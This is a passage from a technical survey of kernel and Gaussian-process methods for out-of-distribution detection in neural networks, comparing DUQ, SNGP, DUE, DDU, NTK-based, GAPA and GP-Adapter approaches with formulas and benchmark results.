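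Other layers can undo the limit too. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of activations, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained ResNets it could increase distances by a factor of up to about 12, with the factor above 1 in 95% of channels. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, while DUE also limits the batch normalisation layers. For convolutions larger than one pixel, both the norm and the resulting limit are approximate.

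*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) offers a partial explanation of why the method may work anyway. It proves that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of images (broad shapes and gradual changes in colour). On natural images, this appeared to hold even when c was above 1. A detector that relies on such features should detect differences in broad layout more easily than differences in fine texture.

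Spectral normalisation alone supplies only the upper bound, so the argument also depends on skip connections. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) normalises a two-layer output stage for vision transformers and notes that this does not make the whole network bi-Lipschitz. If the transformer maps two images to the same features, the output stage cannot separate them.

### DUQ: one centroid per class

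Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method in van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, replaces softmax with a kernel value for each class:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix for class c, e_c is the centroid of that class, n is the number of entries in the centroid, and σ is the length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and flags the input as out-of-distribution if that value is too low. The kernel values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to 0 for an unfamiliar input.

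*probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, sets the length scale to 0.1. Because the formula averages over the entries, a vector that differs from the centroid by 0.1 in every entry is one length scale away.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the kernel value for every class.
2. Compute the loss, which is −log K_c for the correct class plus −log(1 − K_c) for each of the others. This draws the features towards the correct centroid and away from the rest.
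3. Update the network and the matrices W_c by gradient descent.
4. Move each centroid slightly towards the current average for its class, usually keeping 99% to 99.9% of the old position.

Researchers tried networks of this kind in the 1990s but abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients often vanished. The slow centroid updates address the instability, and the separate loss for each class addresses the vanishing gradients.

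Nothing in these four steps determines where unfamiliar inputs end up. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ [‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1]²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes when the pixels change. The two-sided penalty discourages gradient lengths both below and above 1. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ assigned high certainty only near the training data when it used this penalty. The results were much worse with no penalty or with one that discouraged only large gradients.

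van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty "speculative". The gradient of a single number has only one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3,071 directions at right angles to it, and the penalty does not require any sensitivity along them. DUQ therefore does not enforce the lower bound, even though the penalty worked in their experiments. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) drops the penalty and builds DUQ on a network whose structure guarantees both bounds.

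Choosing the penalty's weight λ is also difficult. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends cross-validation. But cross-validation that measures only accuracy on in-distribution data cannot show whether unfamiliar inputs have collapsed onto familiar ones, because this collapse can happen without reducing accuracy.

DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 and blamed noisy centroids. Kotelevskii and colleagues had similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but blamed the gradient penalty. They got DUQ to train after switching to spectral normalisation and choosing the other settings carefully. This supports their explanation but does not rule out noisy centroids. Liu, Lin and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching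 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network.

Another weakness is that an ambiguous input between two centroids can look as unfamiliar as an OOD input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reply that DUQ can learn to place the centroids of overlapping classes close together, as it did for two overlapping Gaussian clusters. They acknowledge that DUQ still has no formal way to tell ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

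### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from Liu, Lin and colleagues, applies spectral normalisation to a residual network and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The features pass through a fixed layer of 1,024 random Fourier features, Φ. A trainable set of weights β_k then produces the logit for each class k:

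logit_k = Φᵀβ_k

The random features turn the Gaussian process into a linear model, so its uncertainty becomes uncertainty about the weights β_k. Because the labels are classes, the posterior distribution of these weights has no closed form. SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The curvature of the log posterior at the peak sets the Gaussian's width. A flatter peak gives a wider Gaussian, because many other weights would fit the data almost as well.

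For each class, the curvature gives a precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_k:

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, and p_ik is the probability that the trained network assigns to class k for example i. The identity matrix I comes from the prior. Training works as usual until the last epoch, when the algorithm adds each batch's contribution to the precision matrix. It then inverts the matrix once. For a new input, the variance is

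σ² = Φᵀ Σ_k Φ

The factor p(1 − p) makes this variance depend on how confident the network is about its training data. The factor is 0.09 for a prediction of 0.9 but only 0.001 for a prediction of 0.999. If 5,000 training images have the same random features, with length 1, their variance is 1/(1 + 450) = 0.002 when every prediction is 0.9, and 1/(1 + 5) = 0.17 when every prediction is 0.999. An input whose features are at right angles to theirs has a variance of 1 in both cases. The more confidently a network fits its training set, the less clearly this variance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

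SNGP uses the variance to reduce each logit before calculating probabilities, with the same approximation as in Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis:

adjusted logit = logit / √(1 + πσ²/8)

This approximates the average prediction over all plausible values of the logit. With two classes, a logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98. If σ² is 10, the adjusted logit is 1.80 and the probability falls to 0.86.

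The variance can reach 10 only if the kernel's amplitude, which sets the prior variance, is at least 10. With a variance of 1, the same adjustment lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.97. The 2022 paper fits the amplitude to held-out in-distribution data and reports that the amplitude generally had little effect on OOD detection, probably because multiplying all uncertainty scores by a constant doesn't change their order.

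That reasoning applies to variances but not to adjusted confidence. Suppose one input has a logit of 4 and a variance of 1, and another has a logit of 3 and a variance of 0.1. Their adjusted confidences are 0.97 and 0.95. If a larger amplitude makes both variances ten times as large, the confidences become 0.86 and 0.93, which reverses their order. Developers who use adjusted confidence as their score should therefore check how much the ranking depends on the amplitude.

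### DUE: deep kernel learning with inducing points

Deep kernel learning puts a neural network inside a kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_base(f(x), f(x′))

The base kernel k_base is often an RBF kernel. The network f and the kernel's settings, such as its length scale, are trained together as parts of one Gaussian process, so the features adapt to the kernel. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the training objective can cause feature collapse.

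For regression, the objective is to maximise the log probability of the training labels:

−½ yᵀA⁻¹y − ½ log |A| + constant, with A = K + σ²I

where K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and |A| is the determinant of A. The first term measures how well the process fits the labels y. At convergence it tends to −N/2 for N training examples, whatever the features are, which leaves the determinant as the part that training can still improve. A smaller determinant gives a better objective.

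The determinant shrinks when training inputs become more alike. For two training inputs with similarity s and a noise variance of 0.01, it is 1.01² − s², which falls from 1.02 at s = 0 to 0.21 at s = 0.9 and 0.02 at s = 1. Training therefore tends to draw features together, as long as the process can still fit the labels. The objective contains no OOD inputs, so it doesn't directly move their features closer to those of the training inputs. But a network that removes differences among training inputs may also remove the differences that would reveal an OOD input.

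Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) uses skip connections and spectral normalisation to keep distances between features meaningful. It first passes a random sample of training images through the network and clusters their features. The cluster centres become the initial inducing points, and the average distance between features becomes the initial length scale. Each training step then normalises the weights, evaluates the Gaussian process and updates the network, kernel and inducing points together. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the labels, which is practical for large datasets and for classification.

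Earlier versions of deep kernel learning needed a separate pre-training stage, and one of them, GPDNN, reduced the features to 25 dimensions. DUE needs no pre-training and uses all 640 features of a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, ten inducing points were enough, and the model took only 3% longer to run than a softmax network. However, using so few points increases the risk of false alarms on rare but legitimate images.

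van Amersfoort and colleagues use inducing points because the random features in SNGP can make its variance too low when there are many training examples. They trained both models on data with an empty region in the middle. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap. With a million, it was as low there as it was near the data, while DUE's remained high.

### DDU: Gaussians fitted after training

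Mukhoti and colleagues question whether a special output layer is necessary. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains a softmax network with skip connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the combined density as its score:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of that class's features. DDU treats an input with low density as unfamiliar and uses softmax entropy to measure whether a familiar input is ambiguous. It therefore separates the two kinds of uncertainty that DUQ combines.

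With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ. This is evidence that a simple density model can match or beat more complicated output layers. However, the comparison scored SNGP by the entropy of its predictions, so it doesn't show that SNGP's Gaussian process is useless. In the 2022 paper, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.984 on the same datasets with the Dempster–Shafer score, K/(K + Σ_k exp(logit_k)), which retains the overall level of the logits. The studies trained their networks separately, so the small difference from DDU means little, but the choice of score clearly matters.

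DDU needs enough images in each class to estimate a covariance matrix. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but a Wide ResNet has 640 features, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 141 directions. The density is undefined unless the developer adds some variance in those directions. The amount added can strongly affect the score, because if it is tiny, even a small deviation along one of these directions looks extreme. The Mahalanobis score has less of this problem because its shared covariance matrix combines data from all classes.

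### How much the constraint itself contributes

DDU keeps spectral normalisation, so its results don't show how much the constraint contributes. The clearest evidence that the constraint helps comes from two-dimensional data. Liu, Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer residual network with a Gaussian process output on a dataset of two crescent-shaped classes and another of two oval ones. Without spectral normalisation, the network's uncertainty still depended heavily on distance from the decision boundary. Adding it made uncertainty grow with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

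On larger tasks the benefit varies. The table gives AUROCs from the 2022 paper for networks with the same Gaussian process output, with and without spectral normalisation.

| Training data | OOD data | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.835 | 0.846 |
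| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Requests to a chatbot | Requests outside its services | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA from known bacteria | DNA from bacteria discovered later | 0.654 | 0.672 |

The constraint made little difference on images. The largest gain, on house numbers with CIFAR-100, was about half the standard deviation across training runs. The gains on text and DNA were larger. The original 2020 paper also reported larger gains on images, but it used a different measure and a different uncertainty score.

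Comparisons that also change the architecture can exaggerate the constraint's effect. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper, adding the constraint raised one deep kernel method's AUROC on house numbers from 0.498 to 0.959, and GPDNN's from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, which was about two percentage points more accurate. Part of the improvement may come from the better network or its skip connections. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports higher entropy on OOD inputs with SNGP than with an ordinary network, but SNGP also changes the output layer as well as constraining the weights.

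*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added spectral normalisation and a skip connection to a small image network and kept the rest of its design fixed. The network was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with house numbers as far OOD inputs. The changes raised the AUROC of a score based on disagreement within an ensemble of output layers from 0.544 to 0.628. A second score, which did not use labels, remained worse than chance on house numbers, which suggests that the features were still poor.

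In a test by Postels and colleagues, stronger regularisation to preserve distances went with worse uncertainty estimates for two of three methods. They trained networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well uncertainty ranked correct predictions ahead of errors. The correlation between regularisation strength and this measure was 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The networks had only three hidden layers of 100 units, so the exact correlations may not hold for large residual networks.

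They also measured how well uncertainty identified errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred or noisy ones. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.782 for ordinary softmax entropy, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU. On simulated street scenes with changing light and weather, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance.

DDU may still be a good OOD detector despite these results, because a blurred photograph can be unfamiliar and still easy to classify. Postels and colleagues found that methods of this kind were competitive at OOD detection. But feature density alone is not a reliable guide to whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. SNGP has an advantage here because its score also reflects how clearly one class leads the others.

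### Pixel distance and meaning

Postels and colleagues suspect that stronger constraints don't reliably help because they preserve Euclidean distance, which means little for images. Adding 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image leaves its content intact, while changing every value in an 8-by-8 patch by 0.4 could cover an animal's head. Both changes move the image the same distance in pixel space, 5.5.

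A bi-Lipschitz network may not treat these changes appropriately. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, either change could move the features by 2.8 to 11. The brighter image could therefore look less familiar than the one with the altered patch.

The 2022 paper argues that preserving surface distance also partly preserves semantic distance, meaning distance in content. If the two distances never differ by more than a fixed factor, bounds on one imply looser bounds on the other. But this factor can be enormous. In text, adding "not" changes the surface very little but can reverse the meaning. If two photographs have the same content but different pixels, their semantic distance is 0 while their surface distance is not, so no finite factor relates the two.

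Preserving pixel distances perfectly would also be undesirable. If L₁ and L₂ were equal, an RBF kernel on the features would be the same as one on the pixels, except for its length scale. D'Angelo and Henning found no length scale that worked well for such a kernel, even on handwritten digits. A useful network has to shrink distances that don't matter and preserve those that do, but the bi-Lipschitz condition does not distinguish the two. Sensitivity can therefore conflict with accuracy, because a network that must represent every change in its input has to represent irrelevant ones too.

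Other training methods supply some of the missing information. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of an image with the same label, so that it learns to ignore those alterations. Contrastive learning draws the features of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. Reconstruction trains the network to rebuild the input from its features, so the features retain information about the input without having to preserve a particular distance. In Postels and colleagues' rotated-digit test, reconstruction had the strongest positive correlation between regularisation and uncertainty quality, at 0.76.

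Augmentation can help more than spectral normalisation. In the 2022 paper, adding AugMix augmentation to the CIFAR-10 network with a Gaussian process output raised its AUROC on house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalisation as well gave 0.976. On CIFAR-100, AugMix alone gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the two together gave 0.870. For photographs, it makes sense to start with good augmentations and test whether spectral normalisation improves the results further. For data such as DNA sequences, where it is harder to know which changes are harmless, spectral normalisation is an option that adds little computation and doesn't require that knowledge.

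## Adding Gaussian process uncertainty to a network already trained

Developers rarely retrain a large pretrained model just to improve OOD detection. Retraining may be too expensive, the original training data may be unavailable, and the new weights would need to be tested again. That rules out methods such as SNGP and DUE, which change how the network learns its features. Scores computed from stored features still work, but they cannot detect differences that the last hidden layer has lost.

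A Gaussian process can use more of a frozen network than its final features. The kernel can compare gradients with respect to all the weights, or the Gaussian process can attach variances to activations inside the network and carry them through to the logits. When each class has only a few labelled images, researchers can also fit small Gaussian processes to the output of a general-purpose vision-language model.

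### The empirical neural tangent kernel

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, but it is nearly linear for small changes to them. Let θ̂ be the trained weights and J(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, calculated at θ̂. The linearised network is

f̃(θ, x) = f(θ̂, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

The linearized network is linear in the weights θ but not in the input x, because J(x) can be nonlinear in x. For a classifier, J(x) has one row per logit and one column per weight, so it has about 11 million columns for ResNet-18.

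Now suppose that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior centred on its trained value, with variance γ². The output of the linearised network is then a Gaussian process, and its kernel is γ² times

k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

This is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same changes to the weights would move both outputs. "Empirical" distinguishes it from the NTK of an infinitely wide network, which does not depend on the trained weights.

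If the linearised network has to reproduce its training outputs exactly, the variance at a new input is

variance(x) = γ² [k(x, x) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*]

This is again the noise-free posterior variance, which equals γ² times the squared distance from the new input's gradient to the span of the training gradients.

In a network with three weights, one output and two training inputs whose gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), changing the third weight affects neither training output, so the training data don't determine it. The output variance is 0 for an input with gradient (1, 1, 0) and 4γ² for one with gradient (1, 0, 2).

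The gradient with respect to the final layer's weights consists of the features. The NTK therefore contains a linear kernel on the features, plus terms from all the earlier layers, and these terms can reveal differences that feature collapse hides. Suppose a network outputs its only feature, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with trained weights of 1 and 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same feature, but their gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 0) and (1, 1000). With γ = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 1,000 training inputs whose values have mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior variances for these two inputs are about 0.00001 and 10.

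Without the noise term, both variances would be 0, because the training gradients span the whole plane. The noise-free formula is useful only if the network has more weights than there are independent training gradients. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten logits, which gives 500,000 gradients, far fewer than ResNet-18's 11 million weights. ImageNet gives about 1.28 billion gradients, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights. If those gradients span the whole weight space, the noise-free formula gives every input a variance of 0, so the detector needs either a noise term or a rule for ignoring minor directions.

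The detector can also miss an unusual input that activates few units, because such an input tends to have a short gradient and therefore a small variance.

### Sampling linearised networks

For CIFAR-10, the table of NTK values between all training gradients would have 500,000 rows and take about a terabyte. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, avoid building it. Their method, NUQLS, estimates the variance from a set of linearised networks:

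1. Copy the trained weights and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ to each one.
2. Starting from these weights, train the linearised network by gradient descent until it fits the training data.
3. Repeat with new noise to get several sets of weights.
4. For a new input, compute the output of each linearised network and take the variance.

The method works because each step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training gradients, so training can change the weights only within the span of those gradients. Training removes the part of the noise that alters the training outputs and leaves the rest. In the three-weight example, it corrects the first two weights and leaves the noise in the third. The networks then disagree only on inputs whose output depends on the third weight.

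Wilson and colleagues prove that the samples have the right distribution for losses such as squared error, provided that the training gradients are linearly independent. The proof does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Larger logits can keep reducing cross-entropy, so there may be no minimum for training to reach. In that case the user has to stop early, and the spread of the samples may depend on when training stops.

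In the paper's tests, NUQLS improved OOD detection for LeNet-5, a small image network. With clothing images as training data, NUQLS had an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.840 for the original network and 0.876 for a deep ensemble. With handwritten digits, NUQLS had 0.930, the original network 0.888 and the ensemble 0.932. On the digits, NUQLS added 106 seconds to the 257 seconds needed to train the original network, while the ensemble took 2,845 seconds.

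These AUROCs use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can be high because an image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar, so they do not test the Gaussian process variance on its own. Wilson and colleagues also propose measuring disagreement by the variance of the largest softmax probability across the samples. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, they found that the distribution of this score separated familiar from unfamiliar images at least as well as it did for a deep ensemble.

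Softmax can hide variation in the logits. With two classes, logit gaps of 8 and 12 give probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999, so the variance of the probability is tiny even though the gaps differ by 4. If an OOD input has large logits, the variance of the logits is the safer score.

### The projected kernel posterior

Another way to get the same variance is to work out directly which weight changes leave the training outputs alone. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the span of the training gradients. The projected kernel posterior is a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on θ̂, with covariance γ²(I − P). It allows no variation within the span and keeps the full prior variance outside it. For a single output, the variance is

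γ² [‖J(x)‖² − ‖P J(x)ᵀ‖²]

If the network has several outputs, one can add up their variances. In exact arithmetic, this is the variance that NUQLS estimates by sampling, but computing it requires no random samples at test time.

The difficulty is storing P. For a network with 200 million weights, 100 directions take 20 billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes. Sketching reduces this by multiplying each direction by a random matrix that shortens it while approximately preserving lengths and angles:

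1. Find the leading directions of the training gradients with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products between the gradient matrix and a vector.
2. Sketch each direction as soon as the algorithm produces it, then discard the full vector.
3. Make the sketched directions orthogonal to one another and store them.
4. For a new input, compute its gradient, sketch it, and subtract the squared length of its projection from the squared length of the full gradient.

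The 100 directions take up only 40 megabytes when each is stored as a sketch of 100,000 entries. Finding them takes about 100 passes over the training data, one for each step of the algorithm.

Keeping only the leading directions turns the score into a reconstruction error, as in kernel PCA but with gradients in place of features. This also prevents the variance from falling to 0 everywhere on ImageNet. The approximation is reasonable because a few directions usually account for most of the variation in a trained network's gradients. For classifiers, the calculation usually weights each gradient by the curvature of the loss, as in SNGP's Laplace approximation, so training examples with very confident predictions have little influence on which directions it keeps.

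Small variances are hard to estimate when they are computed by subtracting one large number from another. If a gradient has a squared length of 100 and its projection has a squared length of 99, the true difference is 1. A 1% error in the projection's squared length can put the result anywhere from 0.01 to 1.99. This matters most for near OOD inputs, whose gradients may lie mostly within the training span.

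### Gaussian processes on the activations

Gaussian process activations (GAPA) leave the weights fixed and add uncertainty to the activations. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025) gave each neuron in the first layer its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and tested the method on regression. They identified the amount of computation the Gaussian processes need for new inputs as an open problem.

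One-dimensional processes also miss unusual combinations of familiar values, as Erdil and colleagues' separate densities for each channel can. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which compares whole vectors of pre-activations, the values that enter a layer's activation functions. A new combination is then some distance from every training vector.

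GAPA keeps the original activations through its choice of prior mean. For a Gaussian process with prior mean m, training points Z and observed values y, the posterior mean is

mean(z) = m(z) + k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ [y − m(Z)]

GAPA uses the network's activation function φ both as the prior mean, m(z) = φ(z), and to produce the observations, y = φ(Z). The term in square brackets is therefore 0, and the posterior mean is φ(z) for every z. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so it still grows with distance from the training points.

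GAPA's variance is better understood as a measure of how unfamiliar the layer's pre-activations are than as uncertainty about the activation, because φ is known exactly. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 7 outputs 7, whether or not it received anything similar during training. The variance expresses this unfamiliarity in a form that later layers can process.

### Inducing points and neighbours

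GAPA needs two approximations to handle large training sets. Before deployment, it runs k-means clustering on the stored pre-activations and keeps the cluster centres as inducing points. For each new input, it finds the 50 nearest centres and uses only these to calculate the variance. This replaces a calculation on the whole training set with a neighbour search and a 50-by-50 system of equations.

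Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer centres can never lower the variance, so they call the approximation conservative. The proof compares the 50 neighbours with the full set of centres, not with the original training data, and a centre can lie where there are no data. Suppose the training points are at 0 and 5 and k-means produces a single centre at 2.5. With a length scale of 1, the variance is near 0 in the middle of the empty gap and 0.998 at both training points. Overestimating variance can also cause false alarms in a detector.

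The method sets the length scale to the median distance between training points, estimated from a million random pairs, and uses it for every neuron in the layer. If an input's 50 neighbours are all one median distance from one another and from the input, the input's variance is 40% of the prior variance. If the input is instead twice that distance from each neighbour, its variance is 97% of the prior variance.

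The shared length scale has a consequence for the independence assumption. All the neurons in a layer use the same distances, so, apart from the small noise term, neuron i has a variance of

c_i² v(z)

where c_i is the standard deviation of that neuron's pre-activation over the training data and v(z) is the same for the whole layer. GAPA therefore computes one familiarity score per layer and multiplies it by a fixed amount for each neuron. The neurons' uncertainties rise and fall together, even though the method treats the errors in their activations as independent.

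### From the activations to the logits

GAPA carries the variances forward alongside the ordinary activations. If a linear layer computes a weighted sum of activations, the variance of the result is

Σ_j w_j² v_j

where v_j is the variance of activation j and w_j is its weight. At a later nonlinearity, the method multiplies the variance by the square of the slope at the current value. If that layer has its own Gaussian processes, they add further variance.

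The formula for linear layers holds only if the activations' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and both weights are 1. Their sum has a variance of 2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 4 if they are perfectly correlated. With weights of 1 and −1, the variances are 2 and 0. Ignoring correlation can therefore make the final variance too low or too high, by an amount that can differ between inputs.

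Bergna and colleagues defend independence by arguing that full covariance matrices are too computationally demanding for wide networks and that the simpler version works well in practice. Their own comparison suggests that correlations can matter. With clothing as training data and handwritten digits as OOD inputs, the entropy score had an AUROC of 0.941 for the independent version and 0.990 for the full version, which took about four times as long to run. A score based on disagreement differed less, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.997 respectively. Another table in the paper lists an entropy AUROC of 0.973 for GAPA on the same task, so the size of the entropy gap is uncertain.

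The slope rule is a rough approximation for ReLU units, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs. If a unit's input has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, the rule gives an output variance of 0. The true variance is about 0.30, because the input is often positive. An unfamiliar input can therefore have high variance at one layer and lose much of it before the logits. The true mean output is also about 0.35, not 0, so GAPA preserves the network's outputs partly because it ignores the effect of variance on the mean.

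GAPA does change the class probabilities, because it reduces each logit according to its variance, using the same formula as SNGP. This can reverse the order of the classes. For example, if one class has a logit of 3 and a variance of 10, and another has a logit of 2.5 and no variance, the adjusted logits are 1.35 and 2.5. A developer can keep the original label by taking it from the unadjusted logits and using the variance only for detection.

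In tests on CIFAR-10 networks with house numbers as OOD inputs, GAPA raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.931 for a ResNet-44 and from 0.924 to 0.953 for a ResNet-56. Processing the test images took about three and a half times as long as with the plain network, or slightly more. In a small network trained on images of clothing, the AUROC was 0.870 with GAPA at the first layer and 0.973 with it at the last. Later layers provide more useful distances, but if an OOD input's activations have become close to those of training inputs by then, GAPA will treat the input as familiar.

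Transformers need a further simplification. Bergna and colleagues found that variance can grow quickly over many layers if it includes uncertainty in the attention weights, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. They therefore treat these weights as certain and carry forward only the uncertainty in the values being combined. As a result, the final variance leaves out errors caused by attention to the wrong part of an unfamiliar input.

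### Few labelled images: GP-Adapter

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on images and captions from the web. It converts an image or a piece of text into a vector, called an embedding, so that matching images and texts have similar embeddings. A developer can use it as a classifier without further training by comparing an image with prompts such as "a photo of a dog".

*GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) adds Gaussian processes to a frozen CLIP model using at most 16 labelled images per class. Each class has one process with an RBF kernel for its images and another with a linear kernel for its text prompts. The kernels differ because image and text embeddings form separate clusters even though CLIP trains them to match. Every example has a target of 1, so each process learns only from its own class.

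With one labelled image, a prior variance of 1 and almost no noise, an input whose similarity to that image is s has a mean of s and a variance of 1 − s², so the mean already measures familiarity. With more images, the mean and variance also depend on how similar the images are to one another.

For each class, GP-Adapter combines the two processes as follows:

mean = 0.15 × image mean + 0.85 × text mean

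variance = 0.15² × image variance + 0.85² × text variance

The text variance has 32 times the weight of the image variance, and only the image variance uses the RBF kernel, which measures distance from the labelled images.

The method then applies softmax to the combined means and multiplies the largest probability by

1 + (σ²_max − σ²_min) / (σ²_max + σ²_min)

where σ²_max and σ²_min are the largest and smallest variances over all classes. A familiar image should be close to one class and far from the others, so its variances should differ widely. If they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor is 1.8. An OOD image should be far from every class, and if its variances range only from 0.8 to 0.9, the factor is 1.06. A low final score marks the image as OOD.

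This factor can fail because each class has its own prior variance. Far from all the labelled images, the image variance for each class returns to that class's prior value. If these differing priors made the combined variances for such an input range from 0.5 to 2, the factor would be 1.6 and the input would look familiar. Equal prior variances would remove this effect.

The length scale also needs care, because a process whose targets are all 1 fits best with a very long length scale, which makes almost every image look similar. Saito and colleagues exclude length scales that fit the examples too well. In a version that also learned its prompts, excluding them raised the average AUROC from 0.929 to 0.936. The cutoff and the weight of 0.15 gave the highest AUROC on the OOD benchmarks themselves, so they may not be the best settings for other data.

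With ImageNet classes and four OOD datasets, GP-Adapter averaged an AUROC of 0.921 using 16 images per class, compared with 0.908 for a standard CLIP score that needs no labelled images. Combining it with LoCoOp, which learns better prompts by gradient descent, raised LoCoOp's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.936. GP-Adapter did about as well as the standard CLIP score with one, two or four images per class, and consistently better with eight or more.

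The variance factor made only a modest difference when Saito and colleagues used GP-Adapter without learned prompts. Most of GP-Adapter's advantage over the standard score therefore seems to come from the means, which include information from the labelled images. The means also change the predictions, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.5% for CLIP with ordinary prompts to 70.3% with GP-Adapter.

### Choosing between the methods

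| Method | What to store | Cost per input | Effect on predictions | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUQLS | One set of weights per sample | One linearised pass per sample | None if the original network supplies the label | Inputs with short gradients or gradients in the training span |
| Projected kernel posterior | Leading gradient directions or their sketches | One gradient per logit | None if used only as a score | The same inputs, and small variances lost to sketching error |
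| GAPA | Cluster centres for each chosen layer | One pass with variances, plus a neighbour search | Probabilities change; the label need not | Inputs with familiar activations, and variance lost at inactive units |
| GP-Adapter | Up to 16 image embeddings and a small matrix per class, plus text embeddings | One embedding and a comparison with every class | Labels and probabilities can change | OOD images with embeddings close to a known class |

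GP-Adapter takes the least computation to set up if CLIP already recognises the classes fairly well. For 1,000 classes with 16 images each, its per-class image kernels have 256,000 entries in total, while a single kernel over all 16,000 images would have 256 million. GAPA suits a network with accessible activations and too many outputs to compute a gradient for each. The gradient methods are worth the extra computation when the last layer may have discarded information that earlier layers still contain.

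Storage can still be a problem for GAPA on large models. Bergna and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, using about 12 million stored vectors per layer. At 3,072 numbers each, these would take about 150 gigabytes per layer. Reducing them to 100,000 cluster centres reduces this to 1.2 gigabytes.

The result of that experiment also depends on the reference data. The stored vectors came from Wikipedia articles, and the OOD inputs were other web pages. With more than about 1,000 centres, GAPA separated these pages from Wikipedia articles better than scaling the model's logits by a single temperature did, even when the temperature was chosen on the test data. But Bergna and colleagues note that the web pages were probably not OOD for LLaMA, whose training data were much broader. If a developer stores activations from only one kind of document, the detector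 may flag many inputs that the model handles well.

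## Setting the threshold and comparing the scores with softmax confidence

A kernel score becomes a detector once someone chooses the value above which it flags an input. The usual rule takes this threshold from in-distribution validation data, as Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, describe. OOD data play no part in it, because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier will receive. The full procedure has five steps:

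1. Set aside some in-distribution data before training the network or fitting the score, and split it into two parts.
2. Fit the score and fix all its settings, including the length scale.
3. Choose a false alarm rate, such as 5%, and place the threshold so that this share of the first part scores above it. With 2,000 inputs, the threshold lies between the 100th and 101st highest scores.
4. Check the false alarm rate on the second part, both overall and for each class.
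5. Measure the share of inputs that the detector misses on several OOD datasets, near and far, and report each result separately.

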